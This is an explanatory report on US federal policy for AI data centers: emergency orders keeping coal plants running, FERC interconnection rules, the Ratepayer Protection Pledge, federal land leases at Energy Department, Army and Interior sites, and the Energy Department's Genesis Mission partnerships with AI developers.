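A data center with a permit still needs electricity. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and in April he made it federal policy to use all available power plants. He also told the Energy Department to prevent plants larger than 50 MW from closing, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*.

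The department relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order plants to run during a war or an emergency. A sudden increase in electricity demand can count as an emergency, and data centers are the main source of new demand in some regions. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can keep renewing it, and a company that breaks environmental law to obey an order is not liable. Between 1977 and 2024 the department issued 21 of these orders in response to heat waves, hurricanes and other short crises. It has issued 61 in the past two years and has kept seven power plants available past their planned retirement dates.

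The main court test involved one of those plants, Consumers Energy's J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. In May 2025, a week before the plant was due to close, the department ordered the company to keep it available. Consumers Energy had spent years preparing for the closure. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its replacement plan after finding that it would provide cheaper, cleaner power and more than make up for the lost generation, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

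Three states and several public interest groups sued, and on September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order. The court held that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). More than 40 similar orders could face legal challenges as a result, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

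On November 14 the department again ordered the Campbell coal plant kept available, this time until February 12, 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that keeping coal plants like it available had "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. By the end of June 2026, complying with the orders had cost Consumers Energy $259 million after subtracting the plant's revenue, or about $20 million a month.

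The Campbell plant supplies the regional grid, so a data center benefits only as one customer among many. An AI developer can't apply for a section 202(c) order, and the government can't shift the benefit from one developer to another.

### New rules for connecting very large users

Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, because engineers have to study whether existing lines and power plants can carry the extra load. States regulate local electricity service. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and the regional organizations that run much of the grid.

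In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for users above 20 MW. His proposals included faster studies, possibly within 60 days, for users who agree to use less when the grid is short of power. Large users might also have to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to FERC.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to show that their existing rules were adequate or propose changes. It did not write a national rule. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports that FERC proposed to define a large user as a commercial or industrial site with a peak load of at least 50 MW. The orders covered connection studies, fair cost sharing, data centers next to power plants and service for flexible users. They did not themselves change any rates or rules, according to Foley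 & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026) reports that FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

The six operators have since filed their proposals, which differ by region, and FERC was still taking comments at the start of December. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarizes them:

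| Grid operator | Main proposals for large users |
|---|---|
| PJM (13 states from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, and Washington, D.C.) | One 12-month study for new users and new power plants together; earlier connection for users who accept cuts |
| Southwest Power Pool (central states) | Service for up to seven years while upgrades are built; a limit on how much other customers pay for each connection |
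| MISO (15 states, mostly in the Midwest) | Standard contracts for recovering costs; financial security; a public dashboard |
| New York | Guaranteed and interruptible service, and a tier for sites that draw nothing from the grid |
| California | Temporary flexible connections, with local utilities in charge |
| New England | Customers who want guaranteed service must bring new power supply; an exit fee |

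PJM has the most at stake. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers to account for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Its new study process would be about twice as fast as the current process, but PJM doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027. A data center that applied then would probably get its study results near the end of 2028.

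The quicker options come with conditions. Under PJM's proposal, a customer who connected early would have to show that it could cut its power use within five minutes of an instruction. If it failed once, PJM would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. A training run can stop and restart from a saved copy, while people using a chatbot expect an answer at once. These terms may therefore suit a training campus better than one that serves users, though stopping would still leave expensive chips idle.

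Under the Southwest Power Pool's proposal, other customers in the region would share the cost of connection upgrades only up to $500,000 per MW of requested load or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit would apply to the 300 MW campus, since $500,000 per MW comes to $150 million. If the upgrades cost $100 million, the campus's owner would owe the remaining $75 million and could pay it over as long as 40 years. The owner would have to provide financial security for the debt and would still owe it if the tenant stopped training or left.

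A faster grid connection doesn't give a data center priority when power runs short. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to reduce power to large new users that hadn't secured matching generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM could still begin a registry of its largest users. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators have to write the rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

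The legal standard behind these cases also limits favoritism among AI companies, because FERC can reject transmission rules that are "unduly discriminatory or preferential". A grid operator could treat a 300 MW customer differently from a 3 MW one, since they affect the grid differently. It would have much more trouble justifying a faster connection for one developer on the grounds that its rival had paused training.

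### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Utilities can recover the cost of new lines and power plants from all their customers, so households may pay for equipment built mainly for a data center. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge to prevent this, according to the American Public Power Association. Anthropic was not among the first signers.

According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not". The pledge doesn't require them to use the power or to train models with it. A developer that stopped training would probably use less electricity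 for a while, but its bill for reserved capacity would stay the same.

Twenty-three governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed the pledge by July, according to Boak and Daly's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). The White House list had grown to 327 organizations by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The pledge is not binding, but in October the Energy Department cited it when urging PJM to protect existing customers from data center costs by changing a plan to buy 6.8 GW of extra generating capacity. FERC had already put that purchase on hold over the same concern, as Howland reported in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026).

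Utilities and lawmakers have made some of these promises more enforceable. Amazon's contract with the Pennsylvania utility PECO sets out what Amazon must pay for grid upgrades. According to Orrick, such contracts often include termination fees and payments for any shortfall in use, and the financial security they require can cover the cost of serving the customer for about ten years. In North Carolina, Duke Energy reached a settlement under which large users would make nonrefundable advance payments for equipment dedicated to them, according to T&D World's *Duke Energy Reaches Agreement on Data Center Customer Protections in North Carolina*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the settlement, which needed state approval.

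In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill on data centers of 100 MW or more. The bill would have required states to consider making these data centers pay the full extra cost of grid upgrades, even if they later stopped buying power, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, but the permitting act that Trump signed in December has similar protections against shifting costs to other customers.

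### What communities and environmental groups object to

Household bills are the most common complaint, and consumer advocates doubt that a voluntary pledge will hold them down. *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026) reports that on November 30 the Ohio Consumers' Counsel and other watchdogs asked FERC to postpone PJM's December auction for generating capacity because demand from data centers could raise bills. Trump expects prices to fall instead, because data center companies will build more generation than they need and sell the surplus. That is possible, but new plants take years to build, and demand is already growing.

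The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, says its members already pay their full costs and that lawmakers shouldn't single them out. It published a review by the consulting firm E3, which looked at more than ten studies and found no historical evidence that data centers raised household bills under existing rates. A state audit in Virginia found that data centers there were covering their costs. But E3 attributed about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centers, so past bills may be a poor guide to future ones. In Oregon, a 2025 law on large users raised data centers' electricity bills by 30% and cut household power costs by 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware. That suggests households had been paying part of the data centers' costs.

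Environmental groups object most strongly to the emergency orders that keep coal plants available. The nonprofit law firm Earthjustice brought the Campbell case for the Sierra Club and a local group, Urban Core Collective. The administration argues that closing plants while demand is rising would risk blackouts, and it cites the severe cold of early 2026. Michigan's approved plan is strong evidence against that argument in Campbell's case, because the replacement sources were supposed to provide more power than the old plant. The argument is more convincing where a utility has no replacement ready.

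Water and noise get less federal attention. Executive Order 14318 covers permits that affect water quality but not how much water a data center uses or where the water comes from, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, criticized the House bill for not addressing many other effects on communities, according to TechRadar's *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. Exemptions from NEPA could add to these complaints, because residents lose a detailed study they could read and challenge.

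Trump's reply to local opponents is mainly about money. In July he urged governors and executives to persuade their communities to accept data centers, and warned that the money would go elsewhere if a community refused. Many communities still refuse. The order speeds up federal decisions, but a county that controls its own zoning can still turn down a data center.

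## Who gets federal land for data centers, and on what terms?

Federal land for data centers has gone to builders, investors and power companies. By the end of November 2026, six sites had a chosen partner, lessee or permit holder, and none of those companies trains frontier models. Among companies that do, OpenAI has come closest to using federal land, as the future tenant of an Ohio campus that will stand partly on Energy Department land. The Energy Department and the Army choose among bidders based mainly on whether they can finance and power a project. The Interior Department mostly responds to companies that apply.

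### What section 9 of the July 2025 order requires

Section 9 of the White House order sets different rules for civilian and military land. The Departments of Energy and the Interior pick suitable sites on their own land and offer "authorizations", a term that can cover leases and other permissions. They must first consult industry, and must also consult the Department of Commerce about which Project Sponsors should receive authorizations.

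The Secretary of Energy consults Commerce but does not need its approval, so the Secretary could choose a company other than the one Commerce recommends. However, Commerce controls other things that sponsors want, including the order's planned loans and grants.

The order gives Commerce no criteria for its advice on land. Under section 9, Commerce could favor a company whose tenants train the largest models or the company that could start building soonest. The choices officials have made are better evidence than the order's text of whether they prefer frontier developers.

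The order directs the Secretary of Defense to lease available military land competitively to Qualifying Projects, a category that includes almost any AI data center above 100 MW. It gives Commerce no role in these leases. The leases must support the Defense Department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs", which helps explain why the Army asks its lessees for backup power. The order doesn't require the Energy or Interior departments to hold a competition, although Energy asked for competing offers at four sites.

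### The Energy Department's four chosen sites

The Department of Energy owns former uranium plants and weapons sites that often have power lines, water and plenty of room. It listed 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025, and in July it chose four to open to private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

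The Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration asked for proposals at three of the sites in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). They offered about 44,000 acres in Idaho, ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres at Savannah River, and two sites at Oak Ridge, one of them next to the national laboratory. The request for Paducah followed in November.

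The winner at each of the three sites would build, run and eventually decommission the project, and would arrange its own grid connection. Officials would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting permits. A frontier AI developer could do well on these criteria, but its lead in AI wouldn't help unless officials read "technological readiness" very broadly.

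The lessee also takes on much of the risk that comes with the land. The Department of Energy offers the sites "as is, where is", and some may need cleaning up after decades of nuclear work, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy solicits proposals for AI data centers and co-located power*. In Idaho, applicants have to buy water rights on the open market because the department isn't offering its own, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. Residents there have raised concerns about the aquifer beneath the site.

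First proposals for Idaho were due on November 7, 2025, and proposals for Oak Ridge on December 1. The department did not name a lessee for either site in its 2026 announcements about its other sites.

The plan for Savannah River is further along. On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that it had selected Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. The project would include a 1 GW data center and about 2 GW of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. The selection is not a lease award, and the project still needs permits and safety and security reviews.

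The Paducah site has more partners. Brookfield would finance, build and run the data center on about 785 acres, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026). NextEra would add up to 2.6 GW of battery storage to its gas plants. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that the campus's 1.8 GW utility supply would support about 1.2 GW of computing. As of August, Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement.

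Members of Congress can influence these choices too. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said in the Department of Energy announcement that he had "personally advocated with the Secretary" for the Paducah project. That doesn't prove his lobbying decided the outcome, and politicians like to claim credit for investment in their state. But no published rule would have stopped him from lobbying for or against a particular company.

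Of everyone involved at the four sites, the Paducah partners come closest to suggesting a preference for frontier developers. According to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), they expect the campus to host "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", but they name none and describe the project as still in its early stages. That expectation is also much weaker than a lease condition. If a prospective tenant stopped training models, Brookfield could look for another or rent to the same company for inference.

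### Portsmouth and Stargate's backers

The Energy Department's biggest project is at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, Ohio, which enriched uranium during the Cold War. The plant isn't one of the four sites, but it was on the department's longer list of 16, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium* (2026).

In November 2025 the Department of Energy proposed leasing out 189 acres at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. It processed the lease as a categorical exclusion under NEPA, which means it did not prepare an environmental assessment or impact statement. *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025) cites the Hall Amendment and the department's rules for transferring land at defense nuclear sites as part of the legal basis. These rules predate the AI boom and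 are meant to help local economies.

By April 2026, Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased federal land for AI and cloud data centers, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). The lease is phased, so the company could take over the land in stages. The Department of Energy (2026) describes the lessee as an affiliate of SB Energy, which agreed to pay for a faster cleanup of the site.

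SB Energy connects the federal site to Stargate. SoftBank owns most of the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. SoftBank and OpenAI invested jointly in SB Energy as part of Stargate, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI also holds warrants valued at $5.5 billion, which give it the right to buy SB Energy shares, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*.

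SB Energy had no operating data center when OpenAI signed its leases for about 8 GW in August 2026. Most of its revenue, about $140 million in the first half of the year, came from renewable energy projects, and it lost $3.2 billion in the same period. Evidently a company could get federal land without having built data centers before, at least if it had SoftBank's backing.

The Energy Department leased out the land months before OpenAI agreed to rent the campus, without waiting for a frontier developer to commit. Officials may have expected OpenAI to come, though, since the Stargate partners had said in the fall of 2025 that they planned a site in the Midwest.

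Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum traveled to Piketon for the announcement in March. They lead the three departments that section 9 names for civilian land. Wright said the project would help "ensure the United States wins the AI race". Commerce also awarded Japanese trade-deal money to the gas plant. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US government owns the planned plant. If so, the government would be an important supplier to the campus as well as one of its landlords.

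#### How much of the campus is on federal land?

Most of the Ohio campus may end up on private land. SB Energy's application to the federal permitting council, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes a site of about 2,700 private acres next to the federal property, with several data centers and gas plants. The company asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit for wetlands and waterways, but not for permitting support from the Energy Department. It expected no federal financing for the data centers.

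Federal officials have since listed a smaller project on the Permitting Dashboard, with two data center buildings on about 1,300 private acres (*PORTS Technology Campus*, 2026). In September 2026 the Corps got more time for its environmental assessment and permit decision, and officials now expect to finish the reviews on January 29, 2027. Because the listed buildings are on private land, SB Energy could get FAST-41's scheduling help without using the department's land, although Latitude Media described the listing as a benefit of the federal lease.

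SB Energy said in June that it hadn't decided how to divide the campus (WOUB, *A company’s plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). Two months later, it was still unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The industry directory Baxtel puts the first of 17 buildings on the 189 leased acres (*SB Energy*). Even if that is right, the federal government would be the landlord for only one building unless it leased out more land.

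A clear financial advantage of federal land is that SB Energy would pay no property tax on it, though the company may get a similar benefit on private land. In a draft agreement of November 18, Pike County (2026) proposed exempting each building from real property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay a total of $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. It would owe $120 million of this by 2029 whether or not any building was running, and then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. The annual payment per building is fixed, so it would not fall if OpenAI switched a building from training to inference.

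Meta has a smaller connection to Portsmouth. According to Latitude Media, the nuclear power company Oklo bought land at the site for a 1.2 GW campus of reactors and has a prepayment deal with Meta. The reactors would supply Meta's own data centers from 2030 at the earliest. Redevelopment of the federal site could therefore benefit two competing frontier developers, OpenAI through its landlord and Meta through its power supplier.

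### What it costs to power a federal site

The terms at these sites reflect the cost of electricity, which RAND estimated for a 1 GW data center at 31 military, Energy Department and private sites under four combinations of power generation. RAND had first assessed the military sites in its study for energy supply, grid systems, other inputs, environmental conditions and governance.

The cost model uses present value, which converts future spending into today's money. If a company spends *C* dollars in year *t* and its cost of capital is *r*, the present value of that spending is

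*C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The results for every year add up to the total cost of powering a site, which makes it possible to compare a site that needs an expensive power plant now with one that is cheap to connect but has high fuel bills for years.

The choice of *r* can change which site is cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that one site needs $4 billion now and nothing later, while another needs $1 billion now and $500 million a year for ten years. In present value, the second site costs about $4.9 billion at a 5% cost of capital, which makes the first cheaper, but only about $3.8 billion at 12%, which makes the second cheaper. In RAND's own comparison, the ranking of sites also depended on financing, as well as on the size of the data center.

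Sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios, and several in the Northeast were consistently near the bottom, but no site came first under every assumption. The best site for one bidder may therefore be a poor choice for another. A company with a strong guarantor can borrow cheaply and might prefer a site with high initial costs, while a company with expensive debt might do better elsewhere.

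RAND recommended that agencies rank sites by energy cost, grid connection and readiness before asking for bids. It also wanted bidders to explain how they would meet the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. It advised agencies to plan the power supply alongside the buildings rather than after awarding a lease.

The study included a workshop in which 14 people from government and industry worked through a fictional crisis at an approved federal site. In the scenario, local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes grew into a national security problem. An exercise this small can't show how likely such an escalation is, but it led RAND to recommend formal rules on who bears the risks, who provides security and who pays for decommissioning.

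### The Army's bases

The Army has conditional deals with Carlyle at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne at Dugway, but the wider effort to attract data centers to military bases has had mixed results. Many developers were wary of federal leases, environmental reviews and base security when they could find similar private sites, according to National Law Review (2026).

The Army changed its approach on November 19, when it asked for proposals at nine bases, including Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Fort Hood in Texas and Fort McCoy in Wisconsin. It wants privately financed power plants, preferably with data centers attached, and won't accept a data center without a power plant. A company could therefore win a lease on one of these bases for a power plant alone, without supporting AI. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027.

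The main terms are:

| Subject | What the Army asks for |
|---|---|
| Length | 25 years at first, with renewals if the bidder can justify them |
| Rent | At least fair market value, preferably as goods or services for the base |
| Backup power | Supply to the base within an hour of a grid failure, for at least 14 days and preferably up to 90 |
| Customers | The lessee finds its own buyers for electricity and computing |
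| Money | The lessee finances everything from environmental review to decommissioning |
| Ownership | A US company with majority American ownership and control |
| Environmental review | The Army must complete it before signing a lease |

The ownership rule would probably exclude SB Energy, because SoftBank is Japanese. But the Energy Department leased land at a different federal site to an SB Energy affiliate, and Japan's government is funding the power plant for that campus.

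The Army's preferences among data centers aren't about frontier AI either. It most prefers secure facilities that can handle classified work, followed by very large facilities for AI and high-performance computing. It also wants a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less, meaning the whole site should draw no more than 115 MW for every 100 MW its computers use. Developers with government customers might gain from the preference for classified work, but a data center running existing models for the military would meet it as well as one training new models.

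The Army does not promise to buy the electricity or the computing. If the lessee's AI tenant stopped needing computers, the lessee would have to find another customer or absorb the loss, and it would still have to supply the base with backup power.

Military land may also help developers avoid some local opposition. On certain bases, the federal government has exclusive legal authority, which can limit state and local regulation. The Army still requires data center bidders to assess likely opposition and explain how they would deal with it, so it evidently doesn't expect a base location to prevent all disputes.

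### Public land in the West

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management controls about 245 million acres, mostly in 12 western states. It is considering 35 data center proposals, according to a count of its records by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, reported in TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land*. Seventeen are for data center campuses and 13 for supporting infrastructure.

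The developer Copia filed 16 of the 35 proposals, in five states, including one for 2,520 acres near Las Vegas. Valar Atomics applied for 9,000 acres, where it would power an AI data center with small nuclear reactors. Many of these projects may never be built, since filing an application costs far less than building a data center.

The Bureau of Land Management has approved one data center, the Townsite project in Boulder City, Nevada. The applicant is Townsite Solar 2, LLC, a Houston company, according to a letter by Nevada congresswoman Dina Titus (2026). In its notice, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, the bureau cited the July 2025 order and the need to speed up permits. It held no public comment period or town hall meetings, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026).

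The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, appealed the approval in July. It objects that the site is desert tortoise habitat and that the project would take water from the Colorado River Basin. Boulder City planned its own appeal. As in RAND's workshop exercise, local opponents are challenging a project after federal approval, although the Nevada dispute has so far been an ordinary legal one.

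Some applicants may have turned to data centers because the administration made other projects harder to build. The Center for Western Priorities argues that Interior Secretary Burgum has made renewable energy nearly impossible to build on public land. In April 2026 Clearway Energy Group asked to replace its application for a Nevada solar project with one for a data center and gas plant. Clearway withdrew the new application in July, probably because of the public reaction to Townsite, according to the center. The center opposes these projects, so its account of the companies' motives may be biased. Still, judging by its name, Townsite Solar 2 also appears to have started as a solar project.

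### How often the lessee is an infrastructure company

The table lists the sites and the main open solicitations. A dash means that the size is not known.

| Site and landlord | Lessee, partner or applicant | Size | Stage | Known AI tenant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | SB Energy affiliate | 189 federal acres, part of a campus with 8 GW of computing | Federal land leased; permits pending for private land | OpenAI | Department of Energy; OpenAI |
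| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Partners chosen July 2026 | None | Department of Energy |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations since July 2026 | None | NNSA |
| Idaho National Laboratory (Energy) | None named | About 44,000 acres offered | First proposals due November 2025 | None | Nuclear News |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None named | Two sites | Proposals due December 2025 | None | Nuclear News |
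| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | — | Conditional deal, March 2026 | None | Soha |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | — | Conditional deal, March 2026 | None | Soha |
| Nine other bases (Army) | Open to bidders | — | Proposals due January 2027 | None | National Law Review |
| Boulder City, Nevada (Interior) | Townsite Solar 2 | — | Approved; under appeal | None | Titus; Center for Biological Diversity |
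| Other public land (Interior) | Copia, Valar Atomics and others | 35 proposals | Under consideration | None | TechRadar |

At all six sites with a named lessee, partner or permit holder, it is an infrastructure company, counting investors such as Carlyle and contractors such as Amentum. Six is a small number, and some of these projects may fail, but the pattern fits the terms. The Energy Department and the Army want a lessee that will raise the money, run the site and clean it up at the end, while frontier developers often prefer to rent computing from someone else.

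An AI developer's progress could still matter indirectly, because the Energy Department judges bidders' financial viability, and a bidder whose tenant has signed a 20-year lease can borrow more easily than one without a tenant. If a tenant paused training and lenders began to doubt its future revenue, its landlord's next bid for federal land might look weaker. So far this seems to be a minor factor, because at Savannah River and Paducah the government chose partners that had not publicly named any AI tenant.

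## What do AI developers give and get in the Genesis Mission?

AI developers work directly with the Energy Department through the Genesis Mission, its program to apply AI to science, while the department's land has gone to infrastructure companies. So far the developers have mostly been giving, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promising AI tools or computing credits. In return they get some prestige and access to the national laboratories' scientists and possibly data. Little of this would help them train larger general models, and a company can join without having a frontier model.

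### What Trump ordered the department to build

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which told the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is supposed to combine the department's supercomputers with cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories, according to the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).

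Suppose a chemist wants a better material for extracting rare earth metals. A model trained on the laboratories' past measurements would propose candidates. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would simulate the candidates on a supercomputer, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the most promising ones. The results would go into the dataset and should improve the next proposals. The Department of Energy hopes that work like this will double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

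Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the Genesis Mission within his department, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Wright chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, as director. Wright also has the final say over which companies get the department's land, so he oversees two kinds of support that an AI developer or its landlord might want.

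The order set these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Energy Secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing available from the government and from industry partners |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments |
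| August 21, 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | Send the president a first annual report, including the results of partnerships with companies |

The department unveiled the platform within the first year, but Gil said a huge amount of work remained to make the laboratories' data usable for AI, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Teams had prepared hundreds of datasets by then, but many scientific instruments still needed upgrading.

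The order provides no money of its own and, like the July 2025 order on data centers, gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

### What 24 organizations signed

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding (MOUs) with 24 organizations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Four were frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta was not on the list. The other organizations included the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, the consulting firm Accenture, and XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions.

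An organization qualified if it had told the department it was interested or already had related projects with the department or its laboratories. These criteria are easy to meet and don't depend on the size of the models an organization has trained.

OpenAI's MOU, for example, provides for sharing information and discussing later agreements on specific projects. More binding commitments are made in other contracts, such as the cooperative research and development agreements that the order mentions. These set out what staff, equipment and facilities the laboratory and the company will each contribute, and who will own any inventions. Federal law doesn't let the laboratory pay the company under these agreements, so an AI developer could sign both kinds of agreement without receiving any federal money.

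Around the time they signed, the three best-known AI developers all offered scientists the use of finished models, which requires inference but no new training. Google gave scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes research hypotheses. Anthropic offered its Claude models and a team of engineers to build tools for the laboratories. OpenAI had already put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

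The department also promised that anything made for Genesis would be "architecture-agnostic". Its announcement doesn't define the term, which normally means that software can run on different kinds of chips and systems. That suits a program whose partners include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq, which sell competing chips. It also protects the laboratories if a supplier raises its prices or leaves.

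The same approach would make AI developers easier to replace. If a laboratory built a chemistry tool that could use either Claude or an OpenAI model, it could switch when one fell behind or became unavailable. Scientists would probably lose some time testing the new model, but the department wouldn't have to rebuild the tool.

### Supercomputers at the national laboratories

Chip makers had a separate arrangement with the department before Genesis began. In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build two supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The plan called for 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Solstice and 10,000 in Equinox. AMD, Oracle and the computer maker HPE agreed to work on two more, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, in a partnership worth about $1 billion.

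The department used to buy its supercomputers outright. A department official told Reuters that in the AMD partnership, the government would host the machines, the companies would provide them and pay the capital costs, and both sides would share the computing power. The companies get a site and a share of the machines' time, and the laboratories get new computers much sooner than through a normal federal purchase.

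Scientists from universities, laboratories and companies usually get time on the department's open supercomputers by submitting research proposals, and they generally pay nothing if they publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results private normally pays the full cost. An AI developer could apply on the same terms as a drug company, but it wouldn't get enough time to train a frontier model.

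The companies' share of the new machines might be more useful to a developer. Solstice would have as many chips as two of the eight buildings at Abilene can hold. Oracle already rents computing to OpenAI at Abilene, and could in principle rent out its part of a laboratory machine too. But the developer would get that computing as Oracle's customer, and it would probably add little to what the largest developers already use.

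### Who pays whom

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. The Department of Energy set up the consortium in February to help companies, laboratories and universities work together. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, together pledged about $700 million.

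Credits cost a company less than their face value. If OpenAI charged twice what it costs to run a model, $200 million in credits would cost it $100 million. Nvidia's software could cost even less to provide, because extra copies are nearly free. Nvidia and AMD also have a commercial motive, since scientists who learn to use their products may buy more later.

Federal research money has mostly gone to organizations other than AI developers. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil said the department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in the first year. It selected the first 278 in July 2026, after offering $293 million for research teams. Universities led 168 of those projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).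 The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy.

Companies are more prominent as partners. They made up 157 of the 342 institutions taking part in the July projects, more than any other group. The department required large teams to include an industry partner when they applied, but only encouraged small teams to have one. An AI developer with popular models would be an attractive partner, but a team could also meet the requirement with a fusion company, a chip designer or a mining firm.

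The Department of Energy added another 12 awards in October, worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its fusion device. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train better biology models. These projects involve training specialized scientific models, which are usually far smaller than the general models that OpenAI and Google sell.

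The largest figure attached to Genesis is more than $5 billion, which neither set of awards accounts for. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed this money and connects it to the 278 projects. It can't all be for them, because the $293 million that the department offered comes to about $1 million per project, while $5 billion would be $18 million each. The $5 billion covers commitments by about 15 agencies, and it is unclear how much of it is new money.

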